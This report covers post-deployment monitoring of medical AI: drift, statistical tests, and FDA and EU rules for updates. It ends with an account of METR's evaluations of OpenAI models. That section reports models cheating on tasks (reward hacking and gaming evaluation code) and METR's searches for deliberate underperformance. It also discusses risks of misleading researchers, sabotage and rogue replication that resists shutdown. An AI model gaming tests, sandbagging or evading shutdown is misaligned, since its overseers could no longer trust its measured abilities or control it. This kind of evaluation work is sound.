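Equipment probably explains part of the change. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Scotland, but 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also point to differences in the mix of cases. They expect threshold adjustments to handle moderate drift, but think large changes in imaging may require retraining.

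Differences in equipment are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme. The auditors found that processing software, settings and radiation doses varied, and that software versions changed over time. They did not test any AI on the images, so it is unclear how many of these differences would matter.

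### When a model changes the outcomes

In all these studies except the one on EuroSCORE, the predictions could not have affected patients' care. Once doctors act on a model, later outcomes no longer test what it originally predicted.

Take an invented model that correctly estimates patients' risk under usual care. Among 1,000 patients, it gives 100 a risk of 40% and 900 a risk of 5%, so it predicts 85 bad outcomes. Doctors give extra treatment to the 100 high-risk patients:

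| Effect of the extra treatment | Bad outcomes | Observed ÷ predicted | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Halves the risk, to 20% | 65 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Cuts the risk to 5% | 50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The model looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. In the last row, its ranking appears no better than chance, although it has helped doctors prevent 35 bad outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off. Retraining it on the new data could be just as harmful, because the new version would learn to rate the high-risk patients as safe, and doctors might then stop treating them.

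Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. They add that using a model can lead staff to measure its inputs more carefully, which is good but can distort the predictions. One remedy is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and test the model on those patients, but this is hard to justify if doctors already believe the model helps.

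### Testing for changed data and for worse performance

A screening service would want to notice a jump like Mia's within days. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose formal tests for two separate questions: whether the data have changed, and whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital will tolerate. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, and raises an alarm if the data are hard to reconcile with it:

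> Data: H₀ is p₀ = p₁
>
> Performance: H₀ is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Here p₀ and p₁ are the data distributions before and after deployment, M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance on them, and τ is the largest acceptable drop.

The answers can differ. The VA's patients grew older, but the c-statistic did not fall, so a sensitive test of the patient data could have raised repeated alarms at a hospital that needed only the ranking. Safer surgery reduces deaths without changing patients' preoperative records, so a test of those records alone could miss it. The choice of M also matters. If M had been the c-statistic, EuroSCORE would probably have passed every year even as its predictions drifted to nearly three times the true rate.

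The performance test, as Dolin and colleagues have written it, can only provide evidence of a decline, although they describe it as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. A hospital with few cases will rarely get an alarm, even if the model has become much worse. To certify that performance has held up, the hospital should instead take a drop of more than τ as the null hypothesis and collect enough data to reject it. Kelly and colleagues used this kind of test to show that Google's system was no more than five percentage points worse than the first human reader.

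### Few labels and frequent looks

Measuring performance requires knowing the true outcomes, which may be scarce or arrive late. The Scottish service would need about 250 women with cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Its screening found 450 cancers in three years, so reaching 250 would take around 20 months. Cancers that screening missed could take up to three more years to be found.

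Kelly and colleagues therefore monitored the recall rate, which is known at once. This is a good way to spot a badly set threshold, but the rate can also rise simply because more women have cancer, and it can stay the same while the AI flags the wrong women.

Another option is a substitute label, such as a billing code or an early laboratory result. Dolin and colleagues warn that these labels can be noisy and can themselves become less reliable over time. They also suggest choosing which cases to label so that a limited number of expert reviews is as informative as possible.

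Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital runs an independent test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A hospital that tests 20 measures or patient groups monthly should expect 12 false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them. A stricter cut-off for each test reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

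Dolin and colleagues point to methods that remain valid however often staff check the results. A simple one keeps a running score. Suppose an AI normally recalls 10% of women, and the service wants to know if this has risen to 30%. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3 (0.3/0.1) whenever the AI recalls a woman and by 0.78 (0.7/0.9) whenever it doesn't. If the true rate is still 10%, the score stays at 1 on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 30%, the score reaches 20 after fewer than 30 women on average. Such a monitor could have detected the Scottish jump within a day or two of busy screening, before any diagnoses were confirmed.

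Developers could instead let a model keep learning from new patients. Dolin and colleagues object that this needs a steady supply of labels, can lower accuracy without anyone noticing, and leaves no fixed version to audit.

### How many devices have a surveillance plan?

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after approval. Dolin and colleagues also use this figure to state that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The true share with some kind of plan could be much higher, because a company could monitor its device without such a study or have a plan that the public document omits.

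The number of authorisations has since more than doubled, to 1,614 by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Newer reviews have counted other kinds of evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found that 3 of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that they accept that the FDA has non-public ways to monitor devices, but object that doctors cannot see the results.

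Reports of harm are uncommon. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, which are lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. These low rates are only weak evidence that the devices keep working well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes the FDA's adverse event database as full of missing and vague entries, with nothing on whether a model's training and validation data were representative. Drift is also hard to report as an event, since a woman called back unnecessarily after an AI reads her mammogram cannot know that the AI's threshold is wrong.

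The FDA has asked for advice on detecting drift in both inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Manufacturers' trade groups oppose special rules for AI, arguing that existing rules require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules might well have caught Mia's jump, since a tripled recall rate creates extra work that staff would complain about. They seem less suited to a slow drift like EuroSCORE's, which people can detect only by comparing years of predictions with outcomes.

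## Approving updates in advance: change plans for medical AI in the United States and the European Union

When monitoring shows that a model has drifted, its maker will usually want to retrain it or change a decision threshold. If the model is a medical device, the maker may first need a regulator's permission. American companies can now ask for that permission in advance, and European law similarly exempts planned changes.

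### What FDA authorisation covers

The FDA authorises a particular device for a stated intended use, based on the evidence in the maker's application. The device's risk and novelty determine which of three main routes the maker takes:

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, known as the predicate |
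| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under general rules and often special rules for that type of device |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from evidence about the device itself |

Almost all AI devices take the first route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices authorised that quarter, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo. For most medical AI, the FDA has concluded that the device is about as safe and effective as an older one. As AuntMinnie points out, clearance does not mean the device improves patients' health.

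In its nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. This is close to geographic external validation.

After a 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader and covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all. The maker judges which changes qualify and records smaller ones in its own files or, for a PMA device, in periodic reports to the FDA.

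AI devices cleared in 2025 waited 150 days on average for clearance, according to Innolitics. While a new application is pending, hospitals have to keep using the old version, even if the maker has a better one ready.

### The three parts of a change plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this delay. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without applying again.

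Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its own authorised plan can face seizure of the device or an injunction.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that reads chest X-rays and flags feeding tubes that may be in the wrong place, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The maker has validated the program for certain X-ray machines, and now wants to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to make it work with other machines.

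**Description of modifications.** The maker lists the changes and the performance each should achieve. It also states how often it expects to update the program, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

**Modification protocol.** This part sets out how the maker will carry out each change:

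- *Data:* where the new X-rays will come from, who will decide whether a tube is misplaced, and how the maker will keep test images away from the developers.
- *Retraining:* which parts of the program may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- *Evaluation:* the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one.
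- *Release:* how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately. For example, training on images from new machines might make the program worse on images from the old ones. The maker then considers how the changes affect each other and what they do together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker collects the images, retrains the program and runs the tests. If the program reaches the planned sensitivity and does as well on the new machines as on the old ones, the maker updates the labelling and releases the new version. If it fails, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes an exception that lets the maker retest if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable when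 a file was corrupted, but interpreting the exception loosely would give a poor update several chances to pass.

Such a plan would have required Mia's maker to test the program on the Scottish mammography machines before declaring it compatible with them, but it would not have stopped those machines from receiving new software. A change plan covers only what the maker does to the model, so the maker still needs to monitor for changes that others make to the systems around it.

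### Changes that do not fit in a plan

The FDA's examples also include changes that need a new application because the plan did not cover them:

- The X-ray program learns to detect a collapsed lung as well, with the same sensitivity and specificity as for feeding tubes.
- A program that assesses skin lesions from ordinary photographs starts to use a heat-sensing camera.
- The same program, designed for doctors, becomes available directly to patients.
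- An imaging system starts to use data from patients outside its intended population.

Even a longer plan could not have covered some of these changes. By law, changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, which specify the disease and the patients, to be too hard to assess in advance. It allows some narrower changes, such as retraining for a subgroup of the original population once more data are available.

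Even a listed change can fall outside the plan. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains its program as planned but has to use a different method to determine the correct answers, so it needs a new application. In terms of the full claim set out earlier, a plan lets the system f change while the population P, the measurement procedure M and the intended use stay largely fixed.

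### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it and its change plan through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, in a study involving the maker, IMVARIA. This version adds another neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out). If these data are missing, the program uses the first version instead.

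The team ran both versions on the 300 patients whose cases had supported the original authorisation:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points from the original version. Version 2 passed easily, since both intervals are well above −10. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones. That is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to show that version 2 is better.

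The margin was wide enough that a version with a true sensitivity of 32% could in principle have passed, although it would find about a fifth fewer cases than version 1. The plan also required the update to meet the original study's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, but the sensitivity target was hardly stricter than the margin.

Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current scanners and patients. If IMVARIA tests several more versions on these 300 patients, it may also choose updates that happen to work well on them. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this and how they will add or substitute newer data. Running both versions on new patients would solve both problems, but confirming diagnoses is expensive and often involves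 surgical tissue, which was available for 94.7% of the patients in this study.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers use change plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Other counts are higher:

| Source | Devices | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
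| Dabek and colleagues | 794 authorised in 2023–2025 | 43 (5.4%) |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 authorised in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics | 295 cleared in 2025 | 30 (10%) |
| Innolitics | 86 authorised in April–June 2026 | 12 (14%), counting any mention of a plan |

The second row comes from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because the separate counts for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Even so, the share is well below a fifth in all of them.

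Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Makers do keep changing their devices. Twelve of the clearances in the second quarter of 2026 were Special 510(k)s, a shorter route for changes to a company's own device. Innolitics reports that the changes included new patient populations and new model outputs. A maker may prefer this route if it can't predict its next change well enough to write a plan for it.

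Hospitals also need to know when a device changes. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans' public descriptions included how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 30% involved writing to users directly. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update and not know to repeat its local validation.

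### Gaps in the original evidence

An update that is no worse than the original is reassuring only if the original was good. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that three of 1,357 devices had been tested on patient outcomes. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they also found 34 registered prospective trials of any kind, and the device's own maker ran 94% of them. Nearly three-quarters of the trials enrolled fewer than 500 patients, and only 27% reported results for any subgroup.

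Public summaries also often omit basic facts about the test patients. Of the 168 summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. Without such details, a hospital cannot reweight the results to match its own patients, as the earlier example did with two age groups. Makers may have given the FDA more details than they published.

Another study linked 60 of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 to 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is early for slow drift and suggests that some faults were there from the start. But many of the devices were new, which alone would raise the share of early recalls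 because there had been little time for later ones.

### FDA rules on real-world performance in 2026

The FDA has no final guidance dedicated to monitoring AI devices in use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that covers the whole life of an AI device and discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. IntuitionLabs, a software company, still listed the guidance as a draft in September 2026.

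A more general rule, the FDA's new quality system regulation, did take effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Baumhardt explains that the standard requires companies to gather information after a device goes on sale, look for trends and use what they learn in later designs. This requirement applies to every maker, with or without a change plan, but it doesn't specify which performance measure an AI company should track or how large a decline should prompt action.

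### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own version of the change plan. It requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, in which the provider or an independent body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

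Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the technical file are therefore exempt. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed the description must be. A description such as "We will retrain the model on new data" might or might not be enough. An FDA reviewer can reject such a vague plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems outside medicine assess themselves, so no outsider has to read the plan.

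A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A hospital could take on these duties by retraining a purchased model in a way its provider had not planned.

None of these rules applies to high-risk systems yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the digital omnibus. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for the rest, which are AI systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the reform largely cosmetic and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

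For now, medical AI in Europe comes under the Medical Device Regulation, which has a separate test for significant changes. The two tests do not match, so an update might be exempt under one law and need a new assessment under the other. The cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell models that never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The proposed reform would add change plans like the FDA's. These would help only with changes that a maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of novel AI often cannot foresee them.

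### Small losses that add up

Once a regulator has authorised a change plan, it no longer reviews each update, so the plan's own tests have to catch bad ones. Fibresolve's plan, like the study of Google's mammography system, used a non-inferiority test, which only rules out a drop in performance larger than a set margin. A version that passes may still be slightly worse, and the next may be slightly worse again.

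Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug research. It can occur there when researchers test each new drug against the last one that passed. If a model starts with an AUC of A₀ and each update may lose up to ε compared with the version before, then after n updates the guarantee is only

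> AUC ≥ A₀ − n × ε.

If each update may lower the AUC by up to 0.02, ten updates that stay within this margin could lower it from 0.85 to 0.65.

That worst case is very unlikely if the tests are sound, because a version that loses the full 0.02 has only about a 5% chance of passing a standard test. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. Suppose a maker proposes ten updates, each 0.01 worse than the version in use, and the test is large enough to pass such an update 80% of the time. On average, eight will pass, lowering the AUC to about 0.77.

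A maker can propose worse versions of a device without intending harm. Feng and colleagues mention attempts to make a device cheaper or simpler, and repeated overfitting to the training data. They also point to less innocent motives, since a product that keeps changing is harder for competitors to beat in a comparison.

A model can get worse over a series of updates even if each one must improve something. In one simulation, an update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. The simulated maker proposed versions that gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, alternating which measure improved. Each pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each version only with the last approved one, the final model was significantly worse than the first on both measures.

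### Which version to compare with

The obvious remedy is to compare every update with the original. This limits the total loss, but it also lets a maker throw away any improvement made since. Suppose early updates raise the AUC from 0.85 to 0.92, and ten worse ones follow. If every test gives the right answer and the margin is 0.02, these are the lowest values each policy allows:

| Each update compared with | Ten declines from 0.85 | Rise to 0.92, then ten declines |
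|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| The original only | 0.83 | 0.83, possibly in one step |
| The original and the latest | 0.83 | 0.83, in small steps |
| Every version approved so far | 0.83 | 0.90 |

In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The second policy, which compared them only with the original, worked about as badly as approving everything.

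The FDA's guidance recommends the third policy, which prevents both the fall to 0.65 and a sudden loss of all the gains. A device could still slide back to slightly below its original level. Feng and colleagues prefer the fourth policy, under which a device can never be more than one margin below its best approved version.

### A total error budget

The chance of a wrong approval grows with repeated tests, just as the chance of a false alarm does in monthly monitoring. If a maker submits ten unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

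Feng and colleagues therefore set a limit for the whole series. In their simulations, one policy kept the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2. Each test uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With an infinitely long window, the budget would never recover, and good updates would become increasingly hard to approve. A second policy gives the maker more budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

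Both policies controlled bio-creep in the simulations while approving most of the useful updates. But they need fresh test data and a fairly stable population. If the ranking of the versions keeps changing as patients change, past results are of little use for predicting which version will be best next month, and Feng and colleagues consider error control extremely difficult.

### One guarantee across many updates

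More recent work tries to keep a single guarantee while developers replace parts of a system. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies a service that answers each question with a set of candidate answers. A miss occurs when the set omits the correct answer. Every new configuration gets a certificate, which is an upper bound on its miss rate based on newly labelled questions.

To stop errors from adding up, Dubey and Huo divide one error budget among all the certificates, including any that the operator calculates and then discards. The operator must also choose the new configuration before collecting the questions that will test it.

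A running score then tracks excess misses, much like the recall-rate monitor described earlier, and carries over through every update. Resetting it each time would discard evidence, so small failures spread over several versions might never trigger an alarm. The probability of any false alarm, over any number of updates, stays below the total budget.

Dubey and Huo replayed stored model outputs with a budget of 5%. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without one. They also replaced a model with a weaker one. The new model's average miss rate was 9.9%, just under the 10% target, when they set its threshold using fresh questions, and 16.4% when they used the old model's scores.

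The certified bound on the miss rate can be much looser than the average. With 100 labelled questions and a 10% target, the bound in this experiment was 17.5%. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't cover free text. Because it monitors only misses, a worse model could meet the same target by returning longer lists of candidates.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) deals with AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. An update must clearly improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect. It must also pass a non-inferiority test against a fixed reference version on every protected ability, using fresh test cases. The developer may replace the reference only after a separate test against the old one. The allowed losses add up, so with a margin of 0.02 each time, two changes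 of reference and one further update could lower performance on a protected ability by 0.06 in total. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but has not yet tried the method on a working agent.

American device law also allows the reference device to change, but it does not require a running total of losses in performance. A company seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its device with the predicate as it was before any changes made under a change plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, however, that version can serve as a predicate, and small losses can accumulate again from there.

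## A third-party evaluation that also covered later models: METR and OpenAI, 2025–2026

An FDA change plan covers future versions of a device, but the maker still tests each version before releasing it. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier AI systems could cause catastrophes, went further in 2025. It tested two OpenAI models and concluded that later ones, which it had not tested, would also be unlikely to pose certain risks.

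### GPT-5 and a margin for improvement

METR spent three weeks evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR tentatively judged three things unlikely:

- that the model would make AI researchers more than ten times faster
- that it could seriously mislead researchers about its own abilities, or sabotage the development of later AI
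- that it was capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring the resources to run independently of humans and preventing anyone from shutting it down.

METR added that the conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

METR had a practical reason to cover later models, since a company can use a model internally, and thieves can copy it, before its public release. If METR had found a serious danger in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed by the time METR got access. For risks that arise before release, an evaluation is more useful if it also covers the next model.

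But the margin was circular, because someone had to evaluate the next model to learn whether its improvement was small enough for the old evaluation to apply. METR acknowledged this problem in November and gave its next claim a time limit instead.

### The time horizon

METR needed a scale to describe how capable a later model might be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it.

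METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hired skilled people to do the task and recorded how long they took. It then has an AI model attempt all the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

> p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

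The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's results dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third and never on another third.

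### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a small improvement

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on 170 tasks. Its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes.

Together, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.82 and a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task. METR thought two of its tasks would take a programmer more than 20 hours: writing a program for choosing when and where to stargaze, and building a text adventure game. The model, or an earlier version of it, failed all ten attempts. That would happen about one time in six if the true chance of success were 16%, so the failures fit the curve but don't confirm it.

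The confidence interval is wide mainly because the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. METR used the same tasks for GPT-5, so this uncertainty affects both models in much the same way. METR could therefore be more confident in its comparison, that the new model was only slightly better than GPT-5, than in its estimate of either model's horizon.

It is harder to say whether the model was on trend. METR had previously found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long term and every four months more recently. The new result was within the 95% confidence interval of both trends, but a much stronger or weaker model probably would have been too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that included the time horizons of the leading models of 2025.

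METR also checked whether it was greatly underestimating the model. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, for which the usual term is reward hacking, and it found seven tasks that seemed to be faulty. Different decisions about these would have raised the estimate:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m |
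| With cheating counted as success | 3h 50m |
| With both changes | 5h 15m |

METR considered even the last figure far from concerning. Because models can often tell when METR is testing them, METR also searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found none.

Even identifying the right version to test was difficult. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the version it had supplied on 7 November was final. On 12 November, it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November. METR obtained its main results after the warning, but some supporting checks used an earlier version.

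### Projecting the next six months

METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It wanted a pessimistic figure, so that a conclusion of low risk would hold even if progress was fast.

1. METR repeatedly drew new samples from its existing results, a method called bootstrapping. Each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
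2. It projected each sample forward at that sample's own growth rate. To allow for OpenAI having had an equally capable model internally before the release, it started the projection 60 days earlier.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded.

If growth is exponential, each projection in the second step has the form

> H(s) = h × 2^((s + 60)/d)

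where h is the starting horizon, d is the doubling time in days, and s is the number of days since the release. The 60 days alone multiply the result by 1.5 if the horizon doubles every 100 days.

By April 2026, the 97.5th percentile was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the November estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. To get there from that estimate, a model would have to double its horizon roughly every three months, or about every six months if it started at the top of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes.

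METR set its final ceiling higher, at 20 hours, because most other extrapolation methods gave results below that. It later received confidential information from OpenAI that made it more confident in the ceiling, but outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

### Why 20 hours would still be low risk

The projection concerns scores on coding tasks. To reach a conclusion about catastrophic risk, METR had to judge what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do in practice.

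METR argued that speeding up AI research tenfold would require almost full automation. If researchers still spend a share r of the original working time reviewing and correcting the AI's output, they can become at most 1/r times faster, even if the AI writes everything instantly. A model that failed half of all 20-hour tasks would need a lot of reviewing, and METR expected r to be above 10% in at least some areas, which would keep the speed-up there below tenfold.

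Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while the police and fraud investigators were trying to stop it. METR thought this very unlikely, especially because agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR also cited its own randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This is good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate practical benefits. But the trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR applied the result to models that would appear up to a year later. The gap between benchmarks and practice could have narrowed by then.

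### Conditions and exclusions

METR's claim applies only if the trend continues without breaks. METR said it could not rule out an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, either of which could make the projection wrong.

The claim also depended on assurances from OpenAI, which METR listed and said it had not independently verified. They included the following:

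- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The measured capabilities fitted the increase in computing power used for training.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

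These questions are useful because METR cannot learn from coding tasks how OpenAI trained a model, and because METR's time horizon would be too low if OpenAI had a much better way of running the model. METR said that the answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 had increased its confidence in the results. But the reliability of an assurance depends on the knowledge and honesty of the people who give it, and they may not know about a problem that nobody has looked for.

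METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

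The evaluation did not cover whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would pursue the goals its developers intended. It also left out misuse, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and the effects of widespread use. METR had assessed the risk of sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5 but dropped it here, because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include and a convincing answer might need much closer work with OpenAI. The November finding of "low risk" therefore covered fewer risks than the August one, although it covered more possible models.

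### What happened within the six months

OpenAI released four notable successors before the period ended in May 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR measured time horizons for the first three but had not published one for GPT-5.5 when it updated its dashboard on 8 May.

Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if cheating counted as success. The article is AI-generated and wrongly defines the time horizon as how long a model can work alone, so its figures deserve less trust than METR's own.

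They are also not directly comparable with the forecast, because METR had changed its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. The estimates for two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Wikiwand gives 3 hours 57 minutes on the new tasks, a rise of 46%.

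In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

If the forecast is scaled up by GPT-5's 55% and then reduced by up to 20%, the upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes becomes roughly 17 to 21 hours. The conversion is crude because the revision did not affect all models equally. But GPT-5.4 is far below the bound if cheating counts as failure, and still below it if cheating counts as success, so on the available evidence the forecast held for this model.

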